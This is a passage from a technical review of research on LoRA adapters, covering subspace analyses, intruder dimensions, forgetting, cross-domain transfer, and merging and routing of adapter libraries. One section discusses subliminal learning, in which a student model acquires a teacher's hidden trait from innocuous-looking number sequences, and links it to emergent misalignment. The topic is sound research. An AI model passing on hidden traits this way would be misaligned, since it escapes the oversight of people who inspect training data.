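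In the same study, Sato and colleagues continued training partly trained adapters in the output subspace learned for the same task, one learned for a different task, or a random one. Averaged over three tasks and both models, accuracy was 58.6% with the task's own subspace, 42.8% with another task's and 42.7% with a random one. The task's own subspace had a large head start, because moving an adapter into a different subspace discards most of what it has learned. But another task's subspace had the same disadvantage as a random one and did no better, which counts against reusing a single adapter's output directions for a different task. This doesn't contradict Kaushik and colleagues' results, because they built their shared bases from at least several tasks.

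Sato and colleagues also cut down trained adapters without retraining them. On grade-school mathematics, the full Qwen adapter scored 61.3% and the base model 32.4%. Keeping only the part of the adapter's update in the learned subspace preserved 95.9% of its energy and scored 53.1%. Keeping only the part in a random subspace preserved 0.6% of the energy and scored 31.3%. They conclude that the useful signal lies in the learned subspace, but the comparison has the same weakness as Kaushik and colleagues' control, because the random version keeps far less of the update.

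Comparing the adapters with the base model's activations is more informative. Sato and colleagues found the directions along which those activations vary most and measured how much of each adapter's energy lay in them. In five cases, the share was between 0.8% and 2.9%, compared with 0.3% to 0.6% for random directions. Almost all of the adapters' energy therefore lay outside the base model's main directions of variation, though slightly less than for random directions.

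The study provides less evidence about where the important directions are. Sato and colleagues report that the strongest effects come from late layers, and from the query, attention-output and feed-forward output matrices. However, they adapted only those three kinds of matrix, and only in the last four of their target layers. The effect of a single direction also varied greatly between models. On grade-school mathematics, deleting the most important direction lowered accuracy by 14.3 points in Qwen but by only 0.8 in Llama. Tests with rotated versions of the basis gave mixed results, so the researchers don't claim that their particular directions are special. They do consider it stable that a small subspace accounts for most of the effect.

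### Changing only the singular values

If a few directions do most of the work, one might hope to recognise them by their singular values. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, give reasons to doubt this. They kept the input and output directions of trained adapters fixed and changed only the singular values, without any retraining. To decide which values to change, they used the gradient G of the loss with respect to ΔW, measured on 128 examples. For the component with output direction u and input direction v, the quantity

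g = uᵀGv

is the rate at which the loss changes as the singular value increases. One version of the method raised the values with negative g and lowered those with positive g, while keeping their sum the same.

This version changed 1,024 numbers and raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a test of common-sense questions from 74.0% to 78.4%. The adapter's directions were evidently useful, but their strengths were not the best possible. In Qwen3-8B, however, the same method lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as those about length and format, from 59.0% to 17.3%. The gradient came from predicting the text of reference answers, so it was a poor guide to satisfying strict formatting rules. The importance of a direction therefore depends on what one measures, even within one adapter.

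Tian and colleagues also reweighted singular values at random, which improved the score in five of the eight combinations of model and task, though mostly by tiny amounts. So a small improvement after editing an adapter is not good evidence that the editor identified its important directions.

### Eliciting or adding

Gröger and colleagues argue that adaptation mostly switches on abilities the base model already has, while Wang and colleagues argue that it adds new directions. The studies used different tasks and measured different things, and both claims can be true of the same adapter.

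Suppose a frozen layer computes max(0, x − 3), where x is 1 for one meaning of a word and 2 for the other. Both outputs are 0, so they don't distinguish the meanings. If an adapter adds 2 to every x, the values become 3 and 4, and the outputs become 0 and 1. The adapted model now has a direction at this layer that distinguishes the meanings, which the base model lacks, but the difference between the meanings was already present in x. A researcher comparing the layer's outputs would find a new direction, while one using Gröger and colleagues' method would find that a constant shift was enough to produce it.

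Sato and colleagues' adapters wrote mostly outside the base model's main directions of variation, and Prasanth K's comparison of sparse autoencoders found little similarity between adapter features and base features. Both results are also compatible with switching on an existing ability, because later layers can respond strongly to a direction along which the base model's activations rarely vary. A constant vector may work because it moves the hidden state somewhere it seldom goes.

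To show that an adapter adds something, one has to show that the base model lacks the relevant information or can't do the relevant computation. Yu (2026) examined this in models that changed their answers to causal-reasoning questions when placeholders replaced meaningful variable names, even though the correct answers stayed the same. Yu trained a weight update to close the gap, then studied its effect by copying activations between runs and by using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. Where the update worked, the evidence suggested that the hidden states had already contained the relevant content before the update and that the model had been using it incorrectly. This supports the view that adaptation elicits existing abilities, at least for this kind of failure.

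Gröger and colleagues themselves found cases in which LoRA does more than that. They invented six rules for classifying lists of made-up words into three groups and tested whether a linear classifier could predict the right group from the base model's hidden states. Shift adapters learned only the three rules for which the classifier succeeded. On one of the other rules, which depended on the number of vowels, the classifier and the shift adapter both stayed close to the 33% expected by chance, but a rank-64 LoRA adapter reached 55% in Llama-3.2-3B and 52% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding a constant was therefore not enough to learn this rule. The base model may well have represented the vowels in a form that a linear classifier can't read, so the LoRA adapter may have added a computation rather than information.

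The stage of pretraining matters too. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters on early versions of OLMo-2-7B to make it answer in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA succeeded with at least 40 scripts, but neither the shared component nor the input-specific part produced any on its own. After 105 billion tokens, the shared component alone produced between 37 and 40. The same task therefore needed an input-dependent update early in pretraining but little more than a constant one later. How much an adapter adds seems to depend on what the base model has already learned, so there may be no general answer for LoRA.

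For word senses, one could find the cause of weak transfer by applying Gröger and colleagues' interventions to Wang and colleagues' adapters, in the training domain and in a new one. If the shared component kept most of its benefit in both domains while the input-specific part helped only in the training domain, the input-specific part would be the cause. If the shared component also stopped working in the new domain, the cause could be a change in the average hidden state, which would weaken transfer even if the adapter had added no new directions.

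## Testing adapters outside the domain they were trained on

An adapter's score in a new domain means little without a baseline, and researchers use three. Comparing the adapter with the base model shows whether fine-tuning in one domain helped or harmed the model in another. Comparing it with full fine-tuning shows whether the low rank of the update matters. Comparing it with a simple classifier trained on the base model's frozen features shows whether changing the model's internal computation is worthwhile.

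Suppose that in a new domain the base model scores 60%, a LoRA adapter 55%, full fine-tuning 50% and a classifier on frozen features 45%. One could truthfully report that LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning, that it beats frozen features, or that it makes the base model worse.

Much of the research concerns forgetting, the loss of abilities the base model had before fine-tuning. These studies test adapters on domains the base model already handled, such as general web text, so an adapter usually does well if it preserves the base model's abilities. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned models on code and mathematics and found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less. LoRA might have forgotten less simply because it fitted the new task less well.

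Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which reached equivalent accuracy. They then measured how well each model still predicted words in a sample of its pretraining text. The LoRA model had forgotten less after every task, so a poorer fit can't fully explain why LoRA forgets less.

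### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared the singular vectors of the adapted matrix, W + ΔW, with those of the original W. After full fine-tuning, the leading vectors closely matched the original ones. After LoRA, some matched none of them, and the researchers call these intruder dimensions. To find them in one matrix:

1. Compute the SVD of W and of W + ΔW.
2. Take the output directions of W + ΔW with the largest singular values, usually the top ten.
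3. Compute the cosine of each with every output direction of W, ignoring the sign.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if its highest cosine is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

In a high-dimensional space, a vector can be nearly perpendicular to every singular vector of W, even when those singular vectors together span the whole space. In four dimensions, the vector (½, ½, ½, ½) has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the four axes. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the axes has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

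In LLaMA2-7B, adapters had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their top ten directions. An adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics also had none. The pattern was the same across random seeds, and training only B produced fewer intruders than training both A and B.

An intruder dimension isn't necessarily a newly learned feature. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the closest of 4,096 perpendicular vectors, so any sufficiently strong update in a random direction would count as an intruder. The test can identify a strong update that doesn't line up with the base model's main directions, but not what that update has learned.

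Intruder dimensions are more clearly linked to forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa-base at several learning rates and checked them repeatedly during training. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text, but no significant correlation with task accuracy. For LLaMA2-7B, its correlation with forgetting was 0.59.

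These correlations could arise because a higher learning rate produces both more intruders and more forgetting. The researchers therefore changed the intruders directly. If u and v are the output and input directions of the strongest intruder in a matrix and σ is its singular value, the edited matrix is

W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

where λ = 1 changes nothing and λ = 0 removes the intruder. For a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 reduced the forgetting caused by fine-tuning by 33.3% and task accuracy by only 0.1%. For a RoBERTa adapter that recognises duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33.2% and left accuracy unchanged. Values of λ above 1 increased forgetting.

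This is good evidence that these components contribute to forgetting. The control is less convincing. When Shuttleworth and colleagues instead scaled down an original singular vector of similar strength, forgetting increased, but that vector belongs to the base model, so we would expect weakening it to damage the base model's knowledge. A better control would shrink the whole update until it had lost the same amount of energy.

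They also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. In this setting, the model lost earlier abilities faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks, and each task added its own intruder dimensions. LoRA's advantage after one task therefore may not hold after several.

### How strong an update has to be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be to create an intruder dimension. Multiply a trained update by a number s. For small s, W + sΔW has nearly the same leading directions as W, and at some point a new one appears. They predict that this happens at

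s* = θ / ((α/r)σ₁(BA))

where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA and θ is a critical strength that depends only on W. If s* is below 1, the update is already past the threshold as trained.

For a square matrix W, θ is 1/φ, where φ is the average of

z / (z² − σᵢ²)

over all the singular values σᵢ of W, and z is a number slightly above the largest of them. As an example, take a large square matrix of random numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2. The formula then gives a θ of about 1. An update only half as strong as the strongest direction of W is enough to create a new leading direction, because it combines with what is already in the matrix.

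The derivation assumes that, relative to W, the update points in a random direction. Xie and Alanwar tested its prediction on 18 adapters for seven base models, including four ordinary transformers and a model without attention. For every adapted matrix, they increased s in small steps until an intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two for an average of 82% of each adapter's matrices.

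That figure is less impressive than it sounds, since giving every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold would have been right for 83%. But this alternative requires the measurements it is meant to predict, and it can't show which matrices are most at risk. The formula separated matrices with intruders from those without, with an average AUC of 89% at the strength used in practice. It has no fitted parameters, but it still requires a choice of z. Moving z within the range Xie and Alanwar considered reasonable typically changes θ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the five ordinary language models, more than the margin of error they allowed. A version that averages two ways of choosing z was right for 98% of matrices, and for 99.7% in six adapters that other people had trained.

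The formula explains why full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders. Suppose θ is 1 and an update has a total size of 4. If the update lies along one direction, its strength there is 4, well above the threshold. If it is spread equally over 400 directions, its strength in each is 0.2, because 400 × 0.2² = 4². In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread the update's energy over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest part outside the base model's main directions typically reached less than 1% of the threshold.

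It also explains why an intruder need not reflect anything the adapter learned. When Xie and Alanwar added artificial updates concentrated in one random direction, intruders appeared in every matrix at almost exactly the predicted strength, while equally large updates along W's own leading directions created none.

### Forgetting and the size of the update

Ordinary training brought some base models much closer to the threshold than others. At rank 256, 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama and none in OLMo-2. The Mistral adapter also caused the most forgetting. The model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 4.71 on Wikipedia text, and its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell from 62.6% to 53.4%.

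Xie and Alanwar then retrained the adapter with a cap on α in each matrix, chosen to keep the update at about 70% of its threshold. The rise in perplexity fell from 4.71 to 1.77, and performance on the mathematical task was at least as good. Two controls suggest that the benefit came mainly from making the update smaller. Reducing α uniformly by the same average amount worked about as well. Halving the learning rate limited the rise to 1.12 and increased accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 68.8%, from 64.6% for the original adapter.

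As predicted, the cap made almost no difference for Qwen, which was well below its threshold. The formula is therefore useful for predicting whether a model will tolerate an ordinary training recipe, but converting the threshold into a value of α still requires a previous run.

The damage can also depend on which matrices carry the update. In Mistral, Xie and Alanwar strengthened the update either only in matrices predicted to be above the threshold or only in those predicted to be below it, adding the same total size in both cases. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. In Qwen and Llama, the damage differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

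To test whether an adapter for one domain helps in another, one has to give the adapted model the same task on new material. The results above don't show whether it helps, because the base model could already handle general text, and an adapted model can forget less of that ability without having learned anything that transfers.

### From one tumour type to others

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2026) tested adapters across domains using microscope images. The task was to tell dividing cells from cells that look like them, which helps pathologists judge how aggressive a tumour is. The images came from five tumour types in dogs and humans, prepared in different laboratories and scanned with several kinds of scanner. The researchers trained on one tumour type, tested on the other four, and repeated this five times for each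 training type.

The table gives the average AUC in percent for rank-16 adapters and for linear classifiers on the same models' frozen features. All the models except DINOv3 were pretrained on pathology images.

| Pretrained model | Linear, same tumour type | Linear, other types | LoRA, same tumour type | LoRA, other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0 | 79 | 66 | 90 | 88 |
| Virchow2 | 79 | 66 | 89 | 87 |
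| Prov-GigaPath | 79 | 66 | 89 | 85 |
| Virchow | 79 | 66 | 86 | 82 |
| UNI | 76 | 64 | 86 | 80 |
| Phikon | 76 | 61 | 81 | 76 |
| DINOv3 (small, general images) | 65 | 58 | 82 | 75 |

With LoRA, H-optimus-0 and Virchow2 performed nearly as well on other domains as on the training domain. This is one of the strongest out-of-domain results for ordinary LoRA, especially since each adapter was trained on only one tumour type.

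The comparison with frozen features overstates how much of this is due to LoRA, though. Ammeling and colleagues trained the adapters on images with random changes in colour, blur and orientation, but trained the linear classifiers on unaltered images. Random colour changes directly prepare a model for different stains and scanners. Training the linear classifiers on similarly altered images would show how much of the advantage remains.

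The comparison with full fine-tuning has a different problem, because the fully trained networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, rather than on pathology images. These networks did see altered images, and their scores still fell from 83–87% in the training domain to 74–76% in the others. But their lower scores could reflect what they had learned before fine-tuning. With LoRA, the small general-purpose model reached 75% on new tumour types, and a fully trained network of the same size reached 76%, which supports this explanation. Much of the robustness probably comes from pathology pretraining, and LoRA makes use of it. Fully fine-tuning H-optimus-0 itself would test this.

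The base models also have no scores without adapters, because they produce features rather than diagnoses, so this design can't test whether an adapter damages something the base model could already do.

### A mathematics adapter on charts and documents

In *MaLoRA* (2025), Zheng, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language models on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, and tested them on ten other benchmarks without further training. Their main comparison is with the base models, and the table shows how many points ordinary LoRA gained or lost relative to each.

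| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | +11.5 | −1.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | +6.3 | −1.3 |
| SimpleVQA (factual questions) | +2.7 | +0.5 |
| OCRVQA (book covers) | +0.9 | −2.7 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| ST-VQA (text in scenes) | −1.2 | −6.2 |
| Remote sensing | −1.6 | +0.5 |
| MMBench (general understanding) | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | −2.5 | −4.8 |
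| DynaMath (mathematics) | −4.0 | +1.0 |

LoRA did worse than the base model on five benchmarks for Qwen and seven for LLaVA. On average, Qwen gained 1.1 points and LLaVA lost 1.7, although both improved on WeMath itself, by 4.5 and 3.5 points respectively.

The mathematics adapter made Qwen worse on both of the other mathematics benchmarks but much better at reading documents and charts, which is odd if the adapter learned mathematics. An adapter trained on DocVQA gained 13.4 points on that benchmark, and the mathematics adapter achieved 86% of that gain without training on any documents. The mathematics adapter most likely learned to answer briefly in the format the scoring requires. This would fit Pulici and colleagues' finding that a tendency to extract answers transfers between articles while facts don't. Scoring the base model after asking it for short answers would be an easy way to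 check.

Some of the losses may also come from poor training rather than poor transfer. Ordinary LoRA lowered the same Qwen model's score on MMStar, a test of visual reasoning, from 65.7% to 61.7% even when Zheng and colleagues trained it on MMStar. When they trained on WeMath with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a compressed copy of the base model, Qwen's ChartQA score fell from 71.8% to 17.4%, while LLaVA's fell by only about a point. Low rank can't explain a drop as large as Qwen's, because QLoRA and ordinary LoRA use the same kind of low-rank update.

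Zheng and colleagues' method trains separate updates for image and text tokens in the key matrices and encourages the two kinds of keys to become more alike. With Qwen, it beat ordinary LoRA on all ten benchmarks, by 0.7 points on average, but scored below the base model on five, which a comparison with ordinary LoRA alone would not have shown.

### From ImageNet to other image collections

In Mohammad, Behera and colleagues' *SD-LoRA* (2026), by contrast, adapting a model to one image collection seems to help with others. The researchers adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to ImageNet. During training, a second network modelled the relations between image patches and class names and influenced the shared LoRA weights. The researchers discarded this network before testing.

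One test kept ImageNet's object categories but changed the kind of image. SD-LoRA improved on unmodified CLIP by 7.5 points on ImageNet and by an average of 3.4 points, slightly less than half as much, on four variants, which include sketches and artistic renditions. The gain was only 1.9 points on photographs chosen to be difficult for image classifiers.

A harder test changed the categories too. The model adapted to ImageNet averaged 75.0% on ten other datasets, including flowers, aircraft and satellite images, compared with 71.3% for PromptKD, the best competing method. Mohammad and colleagues do not include unadapted CLIP in this comparison, but their few-shot results imply that it would average about 65% on the same datasets. Adapting the model to ImageNet therefore doesn't appear to have harmed it elsewhere.

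This improvement is hard to attribute to LoRA because neither test includes an ordinary LoRA adapter. The complete system also has a cache, which compares each new image with stored labelled examples. A cache of ImageNet examples can't help identify a flower species that ImageNet doesn't contain, so it should contribute little on most of the ten datasets. If the cache instead held labelled images from the new datasets, the test would no longer measure transfer from ImageNet alone.

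### Training for unseen domains

The training objective can change how well an adapter transfers even when its rank stays the same. *How Meta-Learning Shapes LoRA Adapter Geometry in Speech Deepfake Detection* (Kukanov, Laakkonen and Hautamäki, 2026) compares two ways of training adapters to recognise artificial speech. Both use the same frozen speech model, rank, data and seeds. One minimises the average error on the training examples. The other uses meta-learning for domain generalisation, which repeatedly divides the training domains into two groups and looks for a training step on the first group that also helps on the second.

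If F and G are the losses on the two groups and w stands for the trainable weights, this method minimises

F(w) + βG(w − η∇F(w))

where β sets the weight of the second group and η is the size of the trial step. For a small step, the second term is approximately β(G(w) − η∇F·∇G). The method therefore rewards weights at which the gradients for the two groups point in similar directions, so that learning from one group also reduces the error on the other.

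Models whose adapters were trained with meta-learning detected artificial speech from unfamiliar sources better than those trained the ordinary way. Kukanov and colleagues used gradients to estimate which parts of each adapter's update the loss was most sensitive to. Meta-learning reduced the effective number of directions these parts covered by up to 33% in the query and key matrices, and increased it by up to 42% in the attention-output matrices. The effects were strongest in the upper layers. The same contrast appeared in the product BA, so it doesn't depend on how the update is split into B and A.

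The experiment shows that a rank limit doesn't determine whether an adapter generalises. The new arrangement of directions may not be what improved performance, since the training objective changed both. One could test this by training an adapter in the ordinary way while imposing the same arrangement.

### Rank and training strength

Researchers often vary the rank to find out whether a small update generalises better. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this on question-answering datasets, some testing reasoning and others recall. LoRA was competitive with full fine-tuning and sometimes better, particularly on reasoning tasks at certain ranks, and the two methods generalised differently outside the training domain. However, choosing the best of several ranks after seeing the results favours LoRA if full fine-tuning is run only once.

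*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports nearly identical scores outside the training domain at ranks 16 and 32 (both 41.5) and 64 (41.4), but a lower score at rank 128 (38.9). The score in the training domain also fell at rank 128, but only from 43.2 to 42.1. The larger adapter may have fit its domain too closely, but changing the rank also changes how strongly the same training recipe affects the model. At rank 64, the ordinary multiplier α/r gave a more balanced model than rank-stabilised LoRA, whose multiplier is eight times as large for the same α.

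*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) argues that LoRA has too little capacity for tasks with many steps. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA in all three domains and at every rank tested. In a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for travel tasks, the best rank-128 approximation of the full update would on average capture only 42.5% of its energy. Yet LoRA's task-success score for travel fell as the rank rose, from 3.69 at the lowest rank to 3.10 at the highest. If capacity were the only problem, a higher rank should have helped, so the training settings may also have contributed. The low energy figure is also weak evidence that an adapter would perform poorly, since Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues found that poorly reconstructed adapters could still work well.

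Training strength explains the results on forgetting better than rank does. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' single-task experiments, a high learning rate was enough to make rank-8 adapters forget more than full fine-tuning, and Xie and Alanwar removed most of Mistral's forgetting at a fixed rank by halving the learning rate. But α alone is a poor guide to strength, because training can make A and B larger to compensate for a small multiplier. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that keeping α at 8 for every rank led to more intruder dimensions and more forgetting than setting it to twice the rank, although task accuracy was the same. Another option for reducing forgetting is to spread the update over more directions, and *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* adds a penalty to training to do this.

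The choice of baseline explains much of the remaining disagreement. LoRA does best in comparisons with frozen features, where an adapter can use whatever the base model learned in pretraining. It does worst in comparisons with a base model that could already do the new task, as in Zheng and colleagues' tests, because fine-tuning can damage that ability. Wang and colleagues' word-sense adapters, which helped in the training domain but generalised less well, fit the same pattern. The most consistent result is that a gain in the training domain is a poor predictor of the size, or even the direction, of the change in other domains.

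### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Models sometimes acquire traits that their training data doesn't appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This is unintended transfer across domains, much like emergent misalignment, except that the training data looks harmless.

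*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the phenomenon to LoRA. If low rank is the cause, a student fully fine-tuned on the same numbers should learn the numbers without picking up the teacher's trait.

The basic mathematics of imitation doesn't require low rank. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs on the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jδ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, up to a constant, and the dot product of this step with δ is

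η(Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any data, including numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher to first order, and usually moves it closer. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this and also produced the effect in a small image classifier trained without LoRA.

With LoRA, the student's first step keeps only the part of this change that lies in the row space of its starting A. If A is random, the dot product with δ is on average only r/d as large, and for a particular A it can be negative. If the teacher was also a LoRA adapter with the same A, and A barely moved in training, all of δ lies in that row space and nothing is lost. The effect could therefore be stronger between LoRA models that share a random start than between those with different seeds.

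This argument covers only a small first step of training, so it doesn't rule out a special role for low rank in a full training run. An adapter with few directions may be more likely to imitate the teacher by activating a general trait already present in the base model. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-one adapters for insecure code may have activated such a trait. But learning rate could matter just as much as rank. A fair test would train students on the same numbers at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, try several learning rates for each, and compare the trait only between students that imitate the numbers equally well. It should also vary whether teacher and student start from the same A matrix.

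## Reusing and combining adapters on new tasks and models

If adapters contain parts that work outside their own task, a library of them should solve tasks that none of them was trained on. The two ways to use a library are merging, which combines several adapters into a single update for every input, and routing, which keeps the adapters separate and chooses among them for each input or token.

The simplest merge is a weighted average of the updates:

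ΔW = c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂ + …

Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately is tempting because the result stays at rank r, while a sum of k adapters can have a rank as high as kr. For two adapters, however, it gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms apply one adapter's B to the output of the other adapter's A. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) points out that there is no guarantee B₁ can use the output of A₂, and the experiments in *LoRA Merging with SVD* confirm that these cross-terms make the merged model worse. The cross-terms also depend on how each adapter's update is factored into B and A. If the second adapter is a copy of the first with the signs of A and B both reversed, the two updates are identical, so averaging the products changes nothing, but averaging the factors gives zero. The problem disappears if all the adapters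 share one frozen A, because averaging B is then the same as averaging the products.

### Choosing an adapter by its response

Some routers need no training. Arrow, a widely used one, favours the adapter whose leading input direction v gives the largest |v·x| for an input x. Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SEQR*, treat such methods as attempts to find the adapter with the largest response, ‖BAx‖, because networks tend to respond more strongly to inputs like their training data. They prove that Arrow doesn't always find it. For example, two rank-one adapters might have input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and singular values 1 and 10. For the input (0.8, 0.6), Arrow prefers the first adapter, although its response is 0.8 and the second adapter's is 6.

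The largest response may not come from the most relevant adapter either. Fleshman and Van Durme trained adapters for ten language tasks, first with a separate A for each and then with one random, frozen A for all. Accuracy was almost the same, averaging 87.3% with the shared A. But with the shared A, the adapter for the DBpedia dataset had the largest average response whatever the input. To make the responses comparable, they subtracted each adapter's average response to its own training data and divided by the standard deviation.

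### How HiLoRA scores adapters and their parts

*HiLoRA* routes in two stages, first choosing adapters for the whole input and then choosing rank-one components for each token:

1. For each adapter, embed 20 of its training examples as vectors and fit a Gaussian distribution to them.
2. Embed the new input as z and give adapter i the score log pᵢ(z) / D, where pᵢ is its Gaussian density and D is the number of entries in z.
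3. Keep every adapter with a positive score. If there is none, keep the c best, where c is the absolute value of the highest score or 3, whichever is larger.
4. Set a budget of 40% of the kept adapters' total rank. Divide it among them at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the score.
5. At each layer and token, use the components of each adapter with the largest values of ax, where a is the component's row of A.

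If the highest score is −7 and every adapter has rank 8, the method keeps seven adapters, which have 56 components in total, and uses 22 of those components. An adapter with a score of −7 gets about 2.7 times as many components as one with a score of −8, up to its limit of eight. In the experiments, familiar tasks typically activated one or two adapters, and unfamiliar tasks activated as many as 11.

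Only the last step uses the adapters' weights. The others compare the new text with each adapter's training text, so they measure how similar the inputs are, not whether the adapter will help. The theorems in *HiLoRA* have the same limitation, since they bound the probability that the router leaves out the adapter with the closest training distribution.

The last step also uses A alone, so multiplying a component's row of A by a constant and dividing its column of B by the same constant, or reversing both signs, can change the component's place in the ranking without changing the update. The ranking may still work in practice, but we can't conclude from it that the selected components are the meaningful ones.

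### Results on task groups missing from the library

The most demanding test in *HiLoRA* used 50 LLaMA2-7B adapters, downloaded from Hugging Face and sorted into ten task groups. The researchers removed one group at a time and tested the remaining adapters on the removed group's tasks. In the table, the task's own adapter is the intended upper bound, and merging all the adapters into one module is the lower bound. The scores average several measures, such as accuracy and word overlap with a reference answer.

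| Missing group | Own adapter | *HiLoRA* | Average of all adapters' outputs | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 63.1 | 46.5 | 43.6 | 11.7 |
| Question answering | 59.7 | 47.0 | 44.9 | 10.1 |
| Sentiment | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 4.2 |
| Translation | 22.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 11.9 |
| Common sense | 67.1 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 15.2 |
| Paraphrase | 66.9 | 53.1 | 49.1 | 7.6 |
| Turning data into text | 44.5 | 28.3 | 27.2 | 24.9 |
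| Coreference | 48.0 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 7.0 |
| Text correction | 54.7 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 6.3 |
| Word-level tasks | 67.0 | 46.1 | 43.1 | 11.5 |

Averaged over the ten groups, the tasks' own adapters score 55.3, HiLoRA scores 44.2 and the merged module scores 11.0. HiLoRA therefore closes about three-quarters of the gap between the merged module and the tasks' own adapters. However, averaging the outputs of all the adapters scores 42.2, so selecting among them adds only two points. Compared with the best competing method in each group, HiLoRA ranges from 1.4 points worse to 2.8 points better. The advertised gain of "up to 55%" is its 55-point lead over the merged module on coreference, which means working out which words refer to the same thing.

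The floor of 11 is suspiciously low. If the averaging of outputs happens within each layer, it is mathematically the same as averaging the products BA, which is also a form of merging. The difference between 42 and 11 would then come from how the researchers merged the adapters rather than from any general incompatibility between them. The task's own adapter isn't a reliable ceiling either, because on coreference every method except merging beat it by at least ten points.

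The most important omission from this comparison is the score of LLaMA2-7B without an adapter. This model has no instruction tuning, so almost any of these adapters might teach it to give short answers in the expected form. Zheng and colleagues' mathematics adapter may have improved scores on documents and charts in this way. The results for FLAN-T5-large, which was already trained on similar tasks, fit this explanation. On sentiment, all the methods scored between 57.7 and 58.6, including plain merging at 57.9.

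### Adapters from strangers, and adapters with random weights

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* did include the base model. It applied its pool of 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct to 62 tasks, using 100 examples of each task. Most of the successful methods were adaptive, meaning they used these examples to tune the merging coefficients. LoraHub tunes one coefficient per adapter, while AdaMerging and the paper's own method tune a separate one for every matrix.

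The researchers also tested a new adapter trained on the 100 examples, first alone and then added to the pool. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Public adapters only | New adapter included |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.7 | |
| Plain average of 30 adapters | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| LoraHub | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| AdaMerging | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| The researchers' method | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| The same, with random weights in the other adapters | | 67.2 |
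| New adapter alone | | 65.7 |

Merging performed much better than the base model but only slightly better than the new adapter. Replacing the public adapters with random numbers of similar size made almost no difference, so what the public adapters had learned probably contributed little to the small gain over the new adapter. The researchers suspect that merging acts as regularisation, reducing overfitting to the 100 examples. However, standard regularisation methods helped less. The best of them, a high rate of dropout, reached 65.9%.

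The 65.2% from public adapters alone is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because tuning the coefficients is a form of training. It fits up to 6,720 numbers to the new task, one for each of seven matrices in each of 32 layers, for each of 30 adapters. The random control kept the new adapter in the pool, so it doesn't show what tuning could achieve with random directions alone.

Adapters did transfer when the researchers replaced the public ones with those they had trained for the other 61 tasks. These helped more than random adapters, but the advantage almost vanished when the researchers left out the 20 most useful. A task therefore seems to benefit only from a few closely related adapters, and a pool of nearly a thousand may contain none.

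### Why adding two facts doesn't combine them

These tests all measure whether an old adapter helps with a new task. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ask whether two adapters together can solve a problem that needs something from both. They argue that this usually fails, and that researchers should stop inventing merging and routing methods until they understand when reuse works.

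Their theoretical argument concerns a transformer with one layer, in which training changes only the output matrix W. A prompt produces a vector of activations h, and Wh gives a score for each possible answer. The rank-one update that changes one answer, with the smallest possible factors, is

ΔW = (e_new − e_old)hᵀ / ‖h‖²

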